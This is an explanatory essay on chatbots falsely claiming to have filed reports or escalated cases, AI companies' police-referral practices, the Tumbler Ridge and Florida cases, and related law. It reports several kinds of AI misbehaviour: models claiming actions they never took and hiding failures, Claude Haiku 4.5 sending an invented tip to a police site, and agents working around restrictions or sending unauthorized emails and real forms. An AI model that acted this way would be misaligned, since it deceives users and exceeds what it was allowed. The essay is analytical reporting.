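Apollo saw something like this in its tests of Astra, which OpenAI summarises in the Astra card. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a person or withheld corrections. But GPT-5.6 Sol traced its own false statement about the equation when challenged, so a model doesn't always stick to an early falsehood. It may matter whether the model has something to inspect, such as a script or a tool log,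 and ChatGPT had nothing to inspect when Brooks asked about his report.

Longer conversations could make this worse or better. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. Two models with similar totals can therefore behave very differently by the end. The study's conversations stopped at 20 turns, whereas Brooks demanded a report three weeks into his.

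A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could set up a support chatbot with a ticket tool that works, fails or is absent, and have a simulated user ask for a ticket calmly or desperately. In half the runs, they could insert a false "I have escalated this" earlier in the chat. They would run each of the 12 combinations a few hundred times and count the replies that claim a ticket without a successful call in the log. This would separate the effects of tools, sycophancy and earlier claims. It couldn't separate the two causes that lie in training, because only someone able to train the model can vary those.

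### Whether to call it lying

Lying usually means saying something you believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. People disagree about whether a language model can do this, and the disagreement came to matter in practice when o3 claimed actions it had not taken.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, complained in *o3 Is a Lying Liar* that o3 "just says things", many of them untrue. He also quoted Peter Wildeford, an early user, who said the model "tries to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts". The word "sneak" suggests an intention to get the false material past him.

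The best evidence that models lie about their actions comes from their chains of thought. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that, in tests with unreliable tools or impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had applied changes. Its reasoning was accurate, but its answer to the user contradicted it. The agent that makes up a file, saves it and reports success also takes several steps that only make sense together as a way to hide a failure. Most people would call either of these lying if an employee did it.

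One reason not to call these false claims lies is that some models leave no record of their reasoning. GPT-4o told Brooks it had raised a flag manually, but there is no chain of thought to show whether anything inside the model represented this as false. It may have had no information about reporting tools, in which case it was closer to someone bluffing about a subject they know nothing about. People sometimes call that lying, but it isn't the same as contradicting what you know. Even where reasoning text exists, it may not reflect everything that produced the answer. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol "knew" it hadn't verified an equation came from OpenAI's monitor, which is itself a language model.

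OpenAI's GPT-5 system card defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, so a false claim of reporting is deceptive whatever the model believed. Anthropic's research on honesty stays closer to the everyday meaning of deception by testing models that generate statements they believe to be false.

The choice of definition affects which remedies look promising. In Anthropic's study, the most effective methods were prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception. These should help a model whose reasoning already shows that the tool failed, but they can do less for one that has never received an accurate list of its tools. That model might answer "I have escalated this" as honestly as it can, and its developer would have to tell it that it has no tool for escalating.

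## When a report is really made: by companies and by models with tools

AI companies do pass some conversations to the police, and a model with a web or email tool can send a message to an outsider by itself. Neither happened when ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that his conversation was awaiting human review. The claim was believable partly because companies do review conversations. In August 2025, three months after that exchange, OpenAI publicly explained when it might call the police.

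### OpenAI's rules on police referral

Midway through a long post about users in mental distress, OpenAI wrote that when it detected users who were planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team that could ban accounts. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people, the company "may refer it to law enforcement". It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

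Al-Sibai described public anger at the news that OpenAI scans chats and may call the police. The exception for self-harm is more relevant to false claims of reporting. When OpenAI published the post, a month after Zane Shamblin's death, its stated practice was still not to refer suicidal users' conversations to the police. Someone in his position had no reason to expect OpenAI to send the police, even if a message on the screen said it would.

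By April 2026 the process had more stages. OpenAI wrote that reviewers pass a limited number of serious cases to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Eight months earlier, the company had said only that it might notify the police. It now said that it does so when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a method or a time.

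OpenAI still decides what counts as imminent and credible, although the new wording sounds like a commitment. The criterion still concerns harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, the April post describes crisis lines, encouragement to contact people they trust, and alerts to the parents of some teenagers. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI doesn't mention telling them when it has referred them to the police.

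### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

In *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, Harrison Dupré summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on that decision. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated tools flagged the account for graphic descriptions of gun violence. Several human reviewers were alarmed enough to urge the company's leaders to alert local officials. The leaders declined, and OpenAI deactivated the account.

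OpenAI's explanation was that it had not identified "credible or imminent planning" of real violence, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. Outsiders couldn't judge how clear the warning had been, because OpenAI had not shared the messages or ChatGPT's replies with the public or the Canadian government by the time BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* appeared, a few weeks after the shooting.

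The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her.

In a letter to Canadian ministers, OpenAI said it would refer the account to the police if it discovered the account today, because it had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago". The letter came only a few weeks after the shooting, so the new criteria were probably in force before the attack. If so, reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria might have led to a referral in time. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect, but OpenAI did not answer.

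OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told BetaKit that he had not yet seen a detailed plan. OpenAI was also asked to review previously flagged cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised for the failure to alert the police. In September 2026 British Columbia sued the company. The suit centres on a duty to warn that no court has yet applied to an AI company (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

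In this case a classifier actually flagged a conversation and people read it, which is roughly what ChatGPT had falsely described to Brooks a month before, but no one told the police. So even if a user were truthfully told that staff had reviewed a conversation, neither the user nor anyone in danger from that user would know from that whether the police knew.

### From a few dozen referrals to hundreds

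In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's staff disagreed about the threshold for reporting users to the authorities. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays another Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, about a meeting at which employees from several departments reviewed about ten cases. Investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often than the usual 15 to 30 times a year at the time. The legal team argued for more privacy, as Altman had done. The company was concerned that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person and their family.

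In one case, OpenAI told the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT's help. It did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates. He had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. ChatGPT played along for hours and advised him where to enter the building. As far as the employees knew, he did not go on to commit violence.

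While ChatGPT was helping the Texan with the fantasy, OpenAI's staff were separately treating it as a possible crime and debating whether to call the police about him. Nothing in the chatbot's replies would have suggested this.

The number of referrals has since grown. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the figure of more than 200 for the quarter, which the company disclosed on 30 October. At that pace OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, between 27 and 53 times the earlier figure. The comparison is rough, since the earlier figure comes from unnamed employees and may not count the same things. More people may also be using ChatGPT, and some of them may be making more threats, but the looser criteria probably explain much of the increase.

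Referrals are still rare. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* says ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so 200 referrals in three months is about one for every 4.5 million weekly users.

OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how many were mistaken. It promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures.

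To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, the company linked to a news report about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. He is accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

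His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, that is a serious gap, because the replies could show that the two were writing fiction or that the chatbot had raised the idea of violence first. They could also strengthen the case against him.

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that any such system "is going to have false positives". His example was automatic reporting of child abuse images, which has caught parents who photographed their own child in the bath.

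The problem is mostly scale. Suppose 900 million people use a chatbot, one in a million of them is planning an attack, and a classifier catches 90% of the planners but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. The classifier would flag 810 planners and about 90,000 other people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. (All these figures except the number of users are invented.) A company that sent every flag straight to the police would overwhelm them with false alarms. Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but they can also remove a correct flag, as OpenAI's leaders did in June 2025.

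Governments can also ask companies for conversations. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for user content and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one case. OpenAI also reports child sexual abuse material it finds to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation that reviews the reports and sends them to the police. These reports may identify the user and include the illegal content.

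### Anthropic's rules and the Florida arrest

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows the company to report to the police in more situations than OpenAI's stated criteria do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* quotes the policy, which lets Anthropic disclose information to the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". That wording covers harm to the user and damage to buildings, neither of which OpenAI gives as a ground for calling the police.

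Google, Meta and xAI make their own decisions about referral, so these two policies may not apply to Gemini or Grok.

Later that month, Anthropic's staff passed a user's messages to the police in Lee County, Florida. Dellinger (2026) gives the times from the arrest report in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'*. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, the user, a 30-year-old woman, allegedly told Claude she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. At 1:07 a.m. the next day, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day.

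Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged a Florida woman's messages to Claude and sent them to human reviewers. According to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'*, a reviewer judged the threat credible and reported it. Officers arrested the woman at home without incident. The charge, dated 30 September, is making a written threat of violence, which can carry up to 15 years in prison. She has not been convicted.

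The county sheriff said she had explained that she used Claude like a diary. That may matter legally, because the Florida statute covers threats that someone sends or posts "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". That wording would be hard to apply to a threat in a paper diary at home, but it might cover one typed to Claude, because Anthropic's staff can read it. A defence lawyer could still argue that she never meant to send the threat to anyone.

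People at Anthropic, not Claude, decided to call the police. Tom's Hardware does not mention Claude or Anthropic warning the woman before the officers arrived. It is unclear what Claude wrote back to her, but its replies could have been sympathetic or alarmed, or not mentioned a report, without changing what the reviewers did.

In August 2026, a user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a Claude chat and said he had bought a rifle. Anthropic told the police, who did not arrest him. OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had written to ChatGPT about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty the same month and received eight years' probation.

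Anthropic's published figures don't show how often the company makes referrals on its own initiative. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from the police, but it doesn't count these referrals.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI can also alert a teenager's parent if the two have linked their accounts. If the company's systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. The parent gets only the information needed to keep the teenager safe and can't read the conversations.

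OpenAI later extended these alerts to violent threats. DonanımHaber's *OpenAI, ChatGPT ebeveyn bildirimlerini şiddet ihlalleri için genişletiyor* reports that the company developed the change with Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence. In October 2026 OpenAI said it would also notify parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence.

ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late, or never, to conversations on teen accounts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to a report by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* cites the report, which came out the same month as the article.

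In the first half of 2026, OpenAI announced a trusted contact feature for adults. A user names someone who will get a notification when the user may need support. In August 2025, the company had considered going further by letting users opt in to having ChatGPT itself contact a chosen person in severe cases.

Such a feature makes a chatbot's claims harder to judge. Suppose ChatGPT writes to a 15-year-old, "Your mum has been told." If the mother's and teenager's accounts aren't linked, the sentence is false. If they are linked, OpenAI's system may have sent an alert or be about to send one, or the reviewers may have decided against it. The chatbot may have no information about any of this. The mother's phone would show whether an alert had arrived, but a teenager who believes the message may wait for her instead of calling her.

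### The invented tip to the Philadelphia police

In the cases so far, people or company systems sent the reports, but on 18 July 2026 a model sent one. At 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect public tips about unsolved killings.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip. "I may have information regarding this case," Claude wrote. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The tip named a street that appeared on the page and placed the sighting in the same period as the killing. It ended, "Please contact me if this information is relevant."

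Claude had not seen anyone, and the page contained no description that a person could match. Claude also left the optional name and contact fields blank, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, so a detective who took the tip seriously could not have replied.

No user had asked for this. In an automated test run by Anthropic, Claude made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Sending a tip is an obvious example task for a page with a tip form.

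The police website marked the message as spam, and it never reached investigators. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam. The filter stopped a message that Anthropic's instructions had failed to prevent, and it might not catch the next one of this kind.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and notified the police on 7 October. Company representatives met police officials the next day. On 9 October the police and Anthropic made the incident public, the police in a statement and Anthropic in a report that also covered several other incidents. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them, but they then found it in the website's records.

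### What Anthropic made of it, and what it changed

Anthropic said that, in the transcript, Claude seemed to be creating example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis might change this view. The task and the empty contact fields are consistent with that interpretation, though an anonymous hoaxer would also leave the fields empty. According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), Anthropic also cautioned that a model's own explanations can't reliably establish its motives.

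The company attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. For example, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy didn't load, the model went to the real site and submitted the real form. In another test, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted a form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

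The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit that label well. Nothing was broken and no restriction blocked Claude. It did roughly what the test asked, on a page where that meant giving false information to the police. Training a model to stop when it meets an obstacle wouldn't obviously prevent this. The model would have to recognise that real people receive what it submits through a form on a live website.

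Claude's homicide tip was not whistleblowing, because Claude had not come across any wrongdoing to report, only a web page about a case the police already knew about. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* nevertheless describes the tip as an attempt to blow the whistle and raises the question of whether Claude is a "snitch".

Anthropic stopped the automated process that had sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). It cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with the safeguards, and moved some tests offline. It also tightened the limits on its web tools and added automatic detection of this kind of behaviour. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026)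 reports that the company is also modifying its training.

Anthropic's new detection blocked all the incidents in its report when the company tested it against them. This was a fairly easy test, because the company already knew what those incidents looked like. The internet cutoff is a stronger measure, but it applies to Anthropic's own evaluations, so on its own it doesn't address cases where a customer gives Claude a browser and a vague instruction.

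Trump administration officials said the same day that they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties about such incidents, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

### Tests in which Claude contacted the authorities

Anthropic had seen a model write to the authorities more than a year earlier, in tests of its behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included the company's first detailed alignment assessment, which examined whether a model acts as its developers intend. In scenarios involving serious wrongdoing, Opus 4 would contact the authorities if it had email access and instructions to act boldly.

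All of those conditions matter. Without an email tool, a model can only write that it has contacted someone. The instruction to act boldly is also unusual, and a shop setting up a support chatbot would have little reason to include it. In *Whistle-Blowing Models*, a commentary on the findings, O'Reilly noted that other researchers had reproduced the behaviour in Claude and other models. O'Reilly did not believe anyone had observed it outside research, but pointed out that any model with tools could in principle do the same.

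Later evidence on this point is weaker. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* covers a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission. This shows that a newer model still overstepped when using an email tool, but not that it wrote to the police.

The O'Reilly commentary argues that such behaviour would be hard to train away. Planning a murder and writing a murder mystery can look alike in text, and long system prompts may contain conflicting instructions, such as to respect privacy and to refuse to help with crime. The commentary also predicts political pressure in favour of reporting, because lawmakers will want AI systems to inform the police once they know that the systems can.

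So far, that pressure has fallen on companies and their staff. Leyton-Brown also argues for a separate system to detect dangerous behaviour. He told CityNews that a psychiatrist forms an opinion of a patient while talking to them, whereas an AI system is just having the conversation. A reviewer can look at earlier conversations and ask an expert, and the company can correct a mistaken ban on appeal.

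For now, it is safer to have people decide whether to report a conversation than to leave the decision to a model, though human review has sometimes gone terribly wrong. In the Tumbler Ridge case, several reviewers wanted to alert the authorities, but the people above them only closed the account. A model that could contact the police directly would not have needed permission, but it would presumably also have reported role-players and novelists, with nobody to check its judgement. The Philadelphia tip shows that a model can send the police a statement with no facts behind it.

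### Telling a real report from a claimed one

A real report needs a person or tool to send it and someone to receive it. It normally leaves a record outside the chat.

| Case | Who or what sent a report | Who received it | Record outside the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Brooks, May 2025 | Nobody, although ChatGPT said it had | Nobody | None known |
| Tumbler Ridge attacker, June 2025 | A classifier, inside OpenAI only | OpenAI's reviewers | The ban on the account |
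| Philadelphia tip, July 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, through a web form | The police tip website | The website's tip records |
| Florida arrest, September 2026 | Anthropic's staff, after an automatic flag | The police | The arrest report and the criminal charge |

The Philadelphia tip arrived, and the police could find it months later, but Claude's statement about a sighting was invented. Nobody received the incident report that ChatGPT described to Brooks, although its contents were broadly fair.

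The procedure in ChatGPT's story, an automatic flag followed by human review, matches OpenAI's description from April 2026. ChatGPT could have learned this pattern from public texts about content moderation on online platforms. So a user who finds that the chatbot's account matches the company's procedures has confirmed only that such procedures exist, and it would be a mistake to treat the match as proof that a report was made. Hourican made a similar mistake when he checked the names of xAI's employees.

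Many users know too little to make even that check. Hi-News.ru (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes on privacy and so has an interest in the result. Only 25% knew that the authorities can obtain chats through the courts. Among those who used AI, 32% had told a chatbot something they hide from people close to them.

Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a diary may type a threat without expecting anyone to read it. News coverage of real referrals, such as the Florida case, may make that mistake less common, but it may also give people more reason to believe a chatbot that falsely writes, "I have alerted the police."

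In both situations, whether the chatbot says it will report a conversation is a poor guide to whether anybody will read it.

Some signs do come from the company, such as a ban. Under the safeguards OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats. These signs show that the company's software or staff have acted on the account, but not that anyone has told the police. The Tumbler Ridge attacker lost her account in June 2025, and the police were not told at the time.

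## How companies and the law respond to false claims of reporting

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published rules requiring their models to be honest about what they can do or have done. None of the rules described below mentions false claims of reporting, though several plainly cover them.

### What the developers' rules require

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) writes that if a model can't fulfil an instruction, it "should be explicit about this" and then follow whatever instructions remain, or decline. This rule has "root" authority, the highest level, so developers and users can't override it. If a user asks ChatGPT to report a conversation and it has no tool for that, the rule requires it to say so.

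Under another rule, the model's own earlier messages have no authority and shouldn't influence how it interprets higher-level rules. A model that has already written "I have escalated this" must therefore still tell the truth when the user asks about the report again.

Truthfulness in general ranks lower. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a default that only explicit instructions can override. Overriding it makes sense when, for example, a novelist wants a scene in which a chatbot calls the police.

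OpenAI updated the Spec on 18 August 2026. The company's *Model Release Notes* list a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on requests that rest on false premises. "Please open a ticket" is such a request when the chatbot has no ticket tool. The notes don't mention reports or contact with staff.

In January 2026, Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model. The constitution lists "being honest about what you did and didn't do" among the standards of good professional work. Anthropic also wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if a developer has restricted what it may discuss, so they can look for help elsewhere.

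Under the constitution, Claude should for now rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. If Claude tells a user that it has alerted the police on its own initiative, it has broken either this rule or, if the claim is false, the honesty rule.

The closest any of the three comes to naming the behaviour is a line in the Grok 3 prompt, which xAI published in May 2025. The line forbids Grok to confirm to a user that it has changed or forgotten a memory. Users delete memories through a menu, so such a confirmation could be false in the same way as "I have filed your report". A similar line about tickets and edits would have applied directly to the case of the user whose Grokipedia edits Grok claimed to forward.

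### Whether models follow the rules

A published rule is weak evidence of what a model will do. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, which it usually writes to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can lag behind a change in the rules or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that don't carry over to new situations.

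OpenAI released a set of tests called Model Spec Evals with its March 2026 post. The tests are meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. Newer models scored better, and OpenAI considers most of the improvement real, though a little comes from judging older models by rules written after their release. With so few examples per rule, a model could score well and still invent case numbers. The tests with broken or missing tools in OpenAI's system cards are more relevant to false claims of reporting, but they don't involve reports either.

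The Spec also covers only the model. If an application displays a fixed message promising that a person will take over, as may have happened in Zane Shamblin's case, the model has not violated the Spec.

### Remedies inside the product

The easiest remedy is to state the chatbot's limits in the system prompt: "You cannot contact staff, open tickets or flag this chat. For a report, send the user to this page." The model can see from its list of tools what it can do, but without such a statement it has to infer what it can't. The statement also gives the model a reporting page to offer the user instead.

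The statement has to match the product, which is hard when versions of the product differ. In October 2026 Willison told ChatGPT to check a code repository once an hour and let him know when a new version of Python arrived. A promise to keep watching something can be reasonable in a version of ChatGPT with background tasks but false in one without them, so a developer who uses the same prompt for both will mislead some users.

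A correct prompt reduces false claims but doesn't rule them out, because it is only more text for the model to read. A company can control ticket numbers more firmly by having the model write a placeholder, which the application replaces with the number from the ticket software's response. If there was no response, the application has no number to insert. The application can also search each reply for anything formatted like a case number and withhold the reply unless the same number appears in a tool result.

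This would have stopped the case number in Daniel Fisk Bennett's chat with Facebook's support agent, if the number was fake, but not the sentence "I'm actually escalating it." To stop that sentence, the company needs a program that recognises claims of a completed action and checks the log for a matching call.

Such a program will misread some replies. Suppose a support chatbot writes 100,000 replies, and 100 of them falsely claim an escalation. The program catches 90 of these. It also mistakes 950 harmless replies for claims, for example because they explain how escalation works, in chats where nobody opened a ticket. It has then flagged 1,040 replies, and fewer than one in ten is a false claim. (All these numbers are invented.)

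An error rate like that would be disastrous for police referrals, but it hardly matters here as long as the application responds by adding a line such as "No ticket has been opened in this chat." That line is true in all 1,040 cases. The company could also permanently display the number of open tickets beside the conversation, which doesn't require a language model.

The check must use the full log, because the model's own input may be incomplete. OpenAI's Spec says that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations and that the user may not know which parts are still in the model's input. An application that shows replies word by word also has to hold back the sentence being checked until the check is done, or correct it afterwards.

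A visible report button lets users report a conversation without relying on the model. Claude and ChatGPT already have feedback buttons, but users who click thumbs-down don't learn whether anyone will read their feedback. With a better button, users would get a receipt by email and find out whether to expect a reply. The button would help most if the chatbot pointed users to it when they asked it to report something.

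A support agent who reads "ChatGPT told me it escalated my case" might look for the case, fail to find it and send general advice on hallucination, which is roughly what Brooks received. The agent needs to know that chatbots make such claims, tell the customer plainly that no report exists, and handle the original complaint as a new one.

### What became of Adler's recommendations

Steven Adler made several recommendations after reading Brooks's conversation. OpenAI has acted on some of them, though it is often hard to tell whether his analysis was the reason.

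| Adler's advice | OpenAI's response so far |
|---|---|
| Stop chatbots misleading users about what the product can do | Partly adopted: a new section of the Model Spec, and training against false claims of completed work |
| Prepare support staff for users in a delusional spiral | No public evidence of a change in how support handles these cases |
| Use the safety classifiers the company already has | Partly adopted: classifiers look for several kinds of harm, but OpenAI isn't known to run the delusion classifiers on live chats |
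| Encourage people to start new chats more often | Partly adopted: reminders to take a break, which leave the old conversation in place |
| Publish more about the problem | Partly adopted: estimates of users in distress, and a safety report promised for early 2027 |

The advice to start a new chat has a technical basis, because a new chat leaves out most of the earlier text that a model might otherwise stay consistent with, including its own false claims. Taking a break and returning to the same chat removes none of that text. If ChatGPT's memory feature is on, some of it may carry over even into a new chat.

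OpenAI published figures in October 2025 on signs of mental health crises among its users. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, which cites the figures in Brooks's complaint, about 0.07% of 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed signs of mania, psychosis or acute suicidal thoughts. The figures don't measure how often ChatGPT claims to have filed a report. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively" on them. Having an outside auditor examine a random sample of logs would avoid that problem.

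### When ChatGPT sends people to journalists

When a chatbot follows the rules and admits that it can't reach anybody, the user still needs help and may have no obvious person to ask. The technology news site 404 Media reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT was sending people with ordinary support problems to the site's journalists.

One of them was a man in Russia who had lost his Instagram account and the 13 years of photos and messages in it. He asked ChatGPT whether he could email Meta. ChatGPT told him this probably wasn't possible and later suggested contacting the press. It gave him a list of outlets and the address of Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, and wrote the email for him in English. When the site's staff asked other people how they had found them, everyone said it was through a chatbot.

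404 Media has received dozens of such requests, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is giving people bizarre advice*. One came from a Verizon customer whose iPhone was stuck in SOS mode. Another person, unhappy with a ChatGPT assistant called Captain NORBERTA, sent a press release, a personal statement and an evidence appendix, all prepared by AI.

The Tom's Guide writer asked ChatGPT about a locked Instagram account and a phone in SOS mode, and got normal troubleshooting steps both times. This doesn't contradict the report, because the Russian user had several exchanges about Meta's review process before ChatGPT mentioned journalists, while the writer started with a simple request for help. The behaviour may appear only after the official options run out.

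In one respect, ChatGPT behaved better here than it did with Brooks. It didn't claim to have sent anything, and the man knew he had to send the email himself. The email reached a real person, but that person couldn't restore an Instagram account, and ChatGPT had encouraged the man to think that a routine problem was news.

Press attention sometimes helps people with locked accounts, as it may have helped Fisk Bennett. But journalists can't help everyone in that position, and the requests for help take up time they would otherwise spend on reporting.

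In an earlier, similar case, people losing touch with reality wrote to Kashmir Hill of the New York Times because ChatGPT had recommended her. ChatGPT described her as "empathetic" and "grounded", according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*. A reporter may at least help someone in a delusional spiral see that their beliefs are false, but a doctor or a relative would be a better first contact.

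Koebler blames the technology platforms, which he says have essentially no customer support. That slightly overstates the problem, since OpenAI has support staff whom some customers eventually reach. But if a company offers no working way to reach a person, making its chatbot more honest changes what customers are told without helping them reach one.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused him the refund because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

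Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

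Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. For this he had to show that:

1. the company owed him a duty of care;
2. its statement was untrue or misleading;
3. it was careless in making the statement;
4. he reasonably relied on it;
5. he suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the company's website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

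The chatbot in that case misstated a policy and didn't claim to have done anything, but the same test would fit fairly well if a support chatbot invented a ticket. The company set up the chatbot to take complaints, so a customer who waits for the promised reply is acting reasonably. Proving the loss is harder, because the customer has to show that a real ticket would have solved the problem sooner and how much the delay cost.

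Brooks would have a harder case on this ground because ChatGPT is a general product, he doubted the report almost immediately, and most of the damage had already happened. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts, even in British Columbia. American courts can ignore the ruling, though a judge may find its reasoning persuasive.

### What Brooks's lawyers plead

Brooks's amended complaint, dated 6 November 2025, is before the Superior Court in Los Angeles. His lawyers devote eight paragraphs to ChatGPT's false claim of escalation and his attempts to reach support. They write that ChatGPT "lied" when Brooks asked it to alert the Trust & Safety team, and they cite OpenAI's answer to Adler.

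The five legal claims are defective design, failure to warn, a negligence version of each, and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Each claim incorporates the whole story by reference, but none specifically mentions the invented report. There is no separate claim for fraud or for misrepresentation, the ground on which Moffatt won.

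The unfair competition claim comes closest to covering ChatGPT's false statements about reporting. In it, the lawyers accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting "core safety capabilities" so that consumers would rely on them. The accusation is about OpenAI's marketing, but the lawyers could argue that ChatGPT's description of a review process was also a misrepresentation. Brooks paid for a subscription, so he can claim a financial loss.

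The lawyers may have adapted the claims from another client's case, which would help explain the gap. In this part of the complaint, they repeatedly call Brooks "her", say he lost a job and an apartment, and request judgment for "Allan Madden". These errors don't affect the evidence in the chat log, and lawyers can usually correct them.

Brooks wants damages and a refund of his subscription. He also asks the court to order several changes, including a ban on false and misleading advice, warnings about psychological dependency, quarterly audits by an independent monitor, and reports to emergency contacts when users express suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs. The ban might cover false claims of reporting, but none of the changes he requests would require a working way to reach staff.

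OpenAI's terms of use may be an obstacle to the lawsuit. According to the complaint, they require disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and limit OpenAI's total liability to $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater. The lawyers say these terms are unenforceable because OpenAI puts them behind an inconspicuous line of text above a large "Continue" button. No court appears to have published a ruling on the terms or on the false escalation, so other users can't yet tell from this case what they could recover.

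### State officials and Washington's chatbot law

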